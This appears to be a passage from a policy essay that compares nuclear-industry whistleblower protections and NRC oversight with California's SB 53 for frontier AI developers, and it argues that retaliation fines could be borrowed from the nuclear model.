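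Employees also depend on the company they accuse. Barnett's case continued after his career ended, and a company can wait much longer than a dismissed worker. SB 53 deals with part of this problem better than AIR21, because the employee can ask a judge for a temporary order within weeks. But it does not help an employee who stays silent to keep her job. A neighbour who sues the plant does not face that risk.

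The third objection is that employees may be quietest where the danger is greatest. At Millstone the NRC inferred from the number of undiscovered problems that some workers were afraid to speak. The number of allegations was still high, because workers who distrusted their managers went to the regulator, while others told nobody. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of safety. When allegations from Millstone fell in 1998, the NRC's staff treated this as a good sign only after checking it against employee surveys and the overseers' observations. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish figures on employees' reports, but SB 53 gives him no power to survey the staff of a company whose employees make no reports.

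### What made the nuclear model work

Nuclear law can do without citizen suits partly because the regulator has powers that no authority has over AI developers, the most important of which is licensing. The NRC kept Millstone's reactors shut until the company changed how it treated employees, and the company lost revenue each month they were closed. A frontier developer needs no permission to train or release a model in California, so the attorney general has none to withhold.

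The NRC also writes many of the rules and must approve certain changes to a plant's licence. To get its refuelling practice accepted, Northeast had to apply for a licence amendment, defend it before the NRC's technical staff and allow the public to request a hearing. A frontier developer can drop a test from its own framework without outside approval.

A third difference is that resident inspectors work at every operating American reactor. They can read the logs and watch the work, so they can check a worker's report the same day. SB 53 provides no inspectors. The closest equivalent in the state laws is the independent auditor that Illinois will require from 2028, but that auditor is someone the company hires to review its compliance, not a government official working on site.

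None of this guarantees safety, since inspectors were stationed at Millstone throughout the years when its problems accumulated. Boeing also needs the FAA's approval for its aircraft, but the FAA delegates much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. This is closer to the arrangement in SB 53, under which developers design and assess their own safeguards. A regulator that relies on a company's staff for technical judgement needs those staff to be able to disagree with their managers, which whistleblower protection is supposed to ensure.

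Copying the whole system of nuclear regulation would be difficult. Reactors are few, stay in one place and resemble one another, and engineers agree on how to test most of their safety systems. AI researchers do not yet agree on which tests show that a model is safe, so a licence might be weak evidence of safety. The rule against retaliation would be easier to borrow because enforcing it would not require the state to decide in advance what a safe model is. California could let the attorney general fine a developer that punishes a whistleblower, as the NRC can fine nuclear licensees under 10 CFR 50.7, and let a court appoint an outside overseer after repeated violations.
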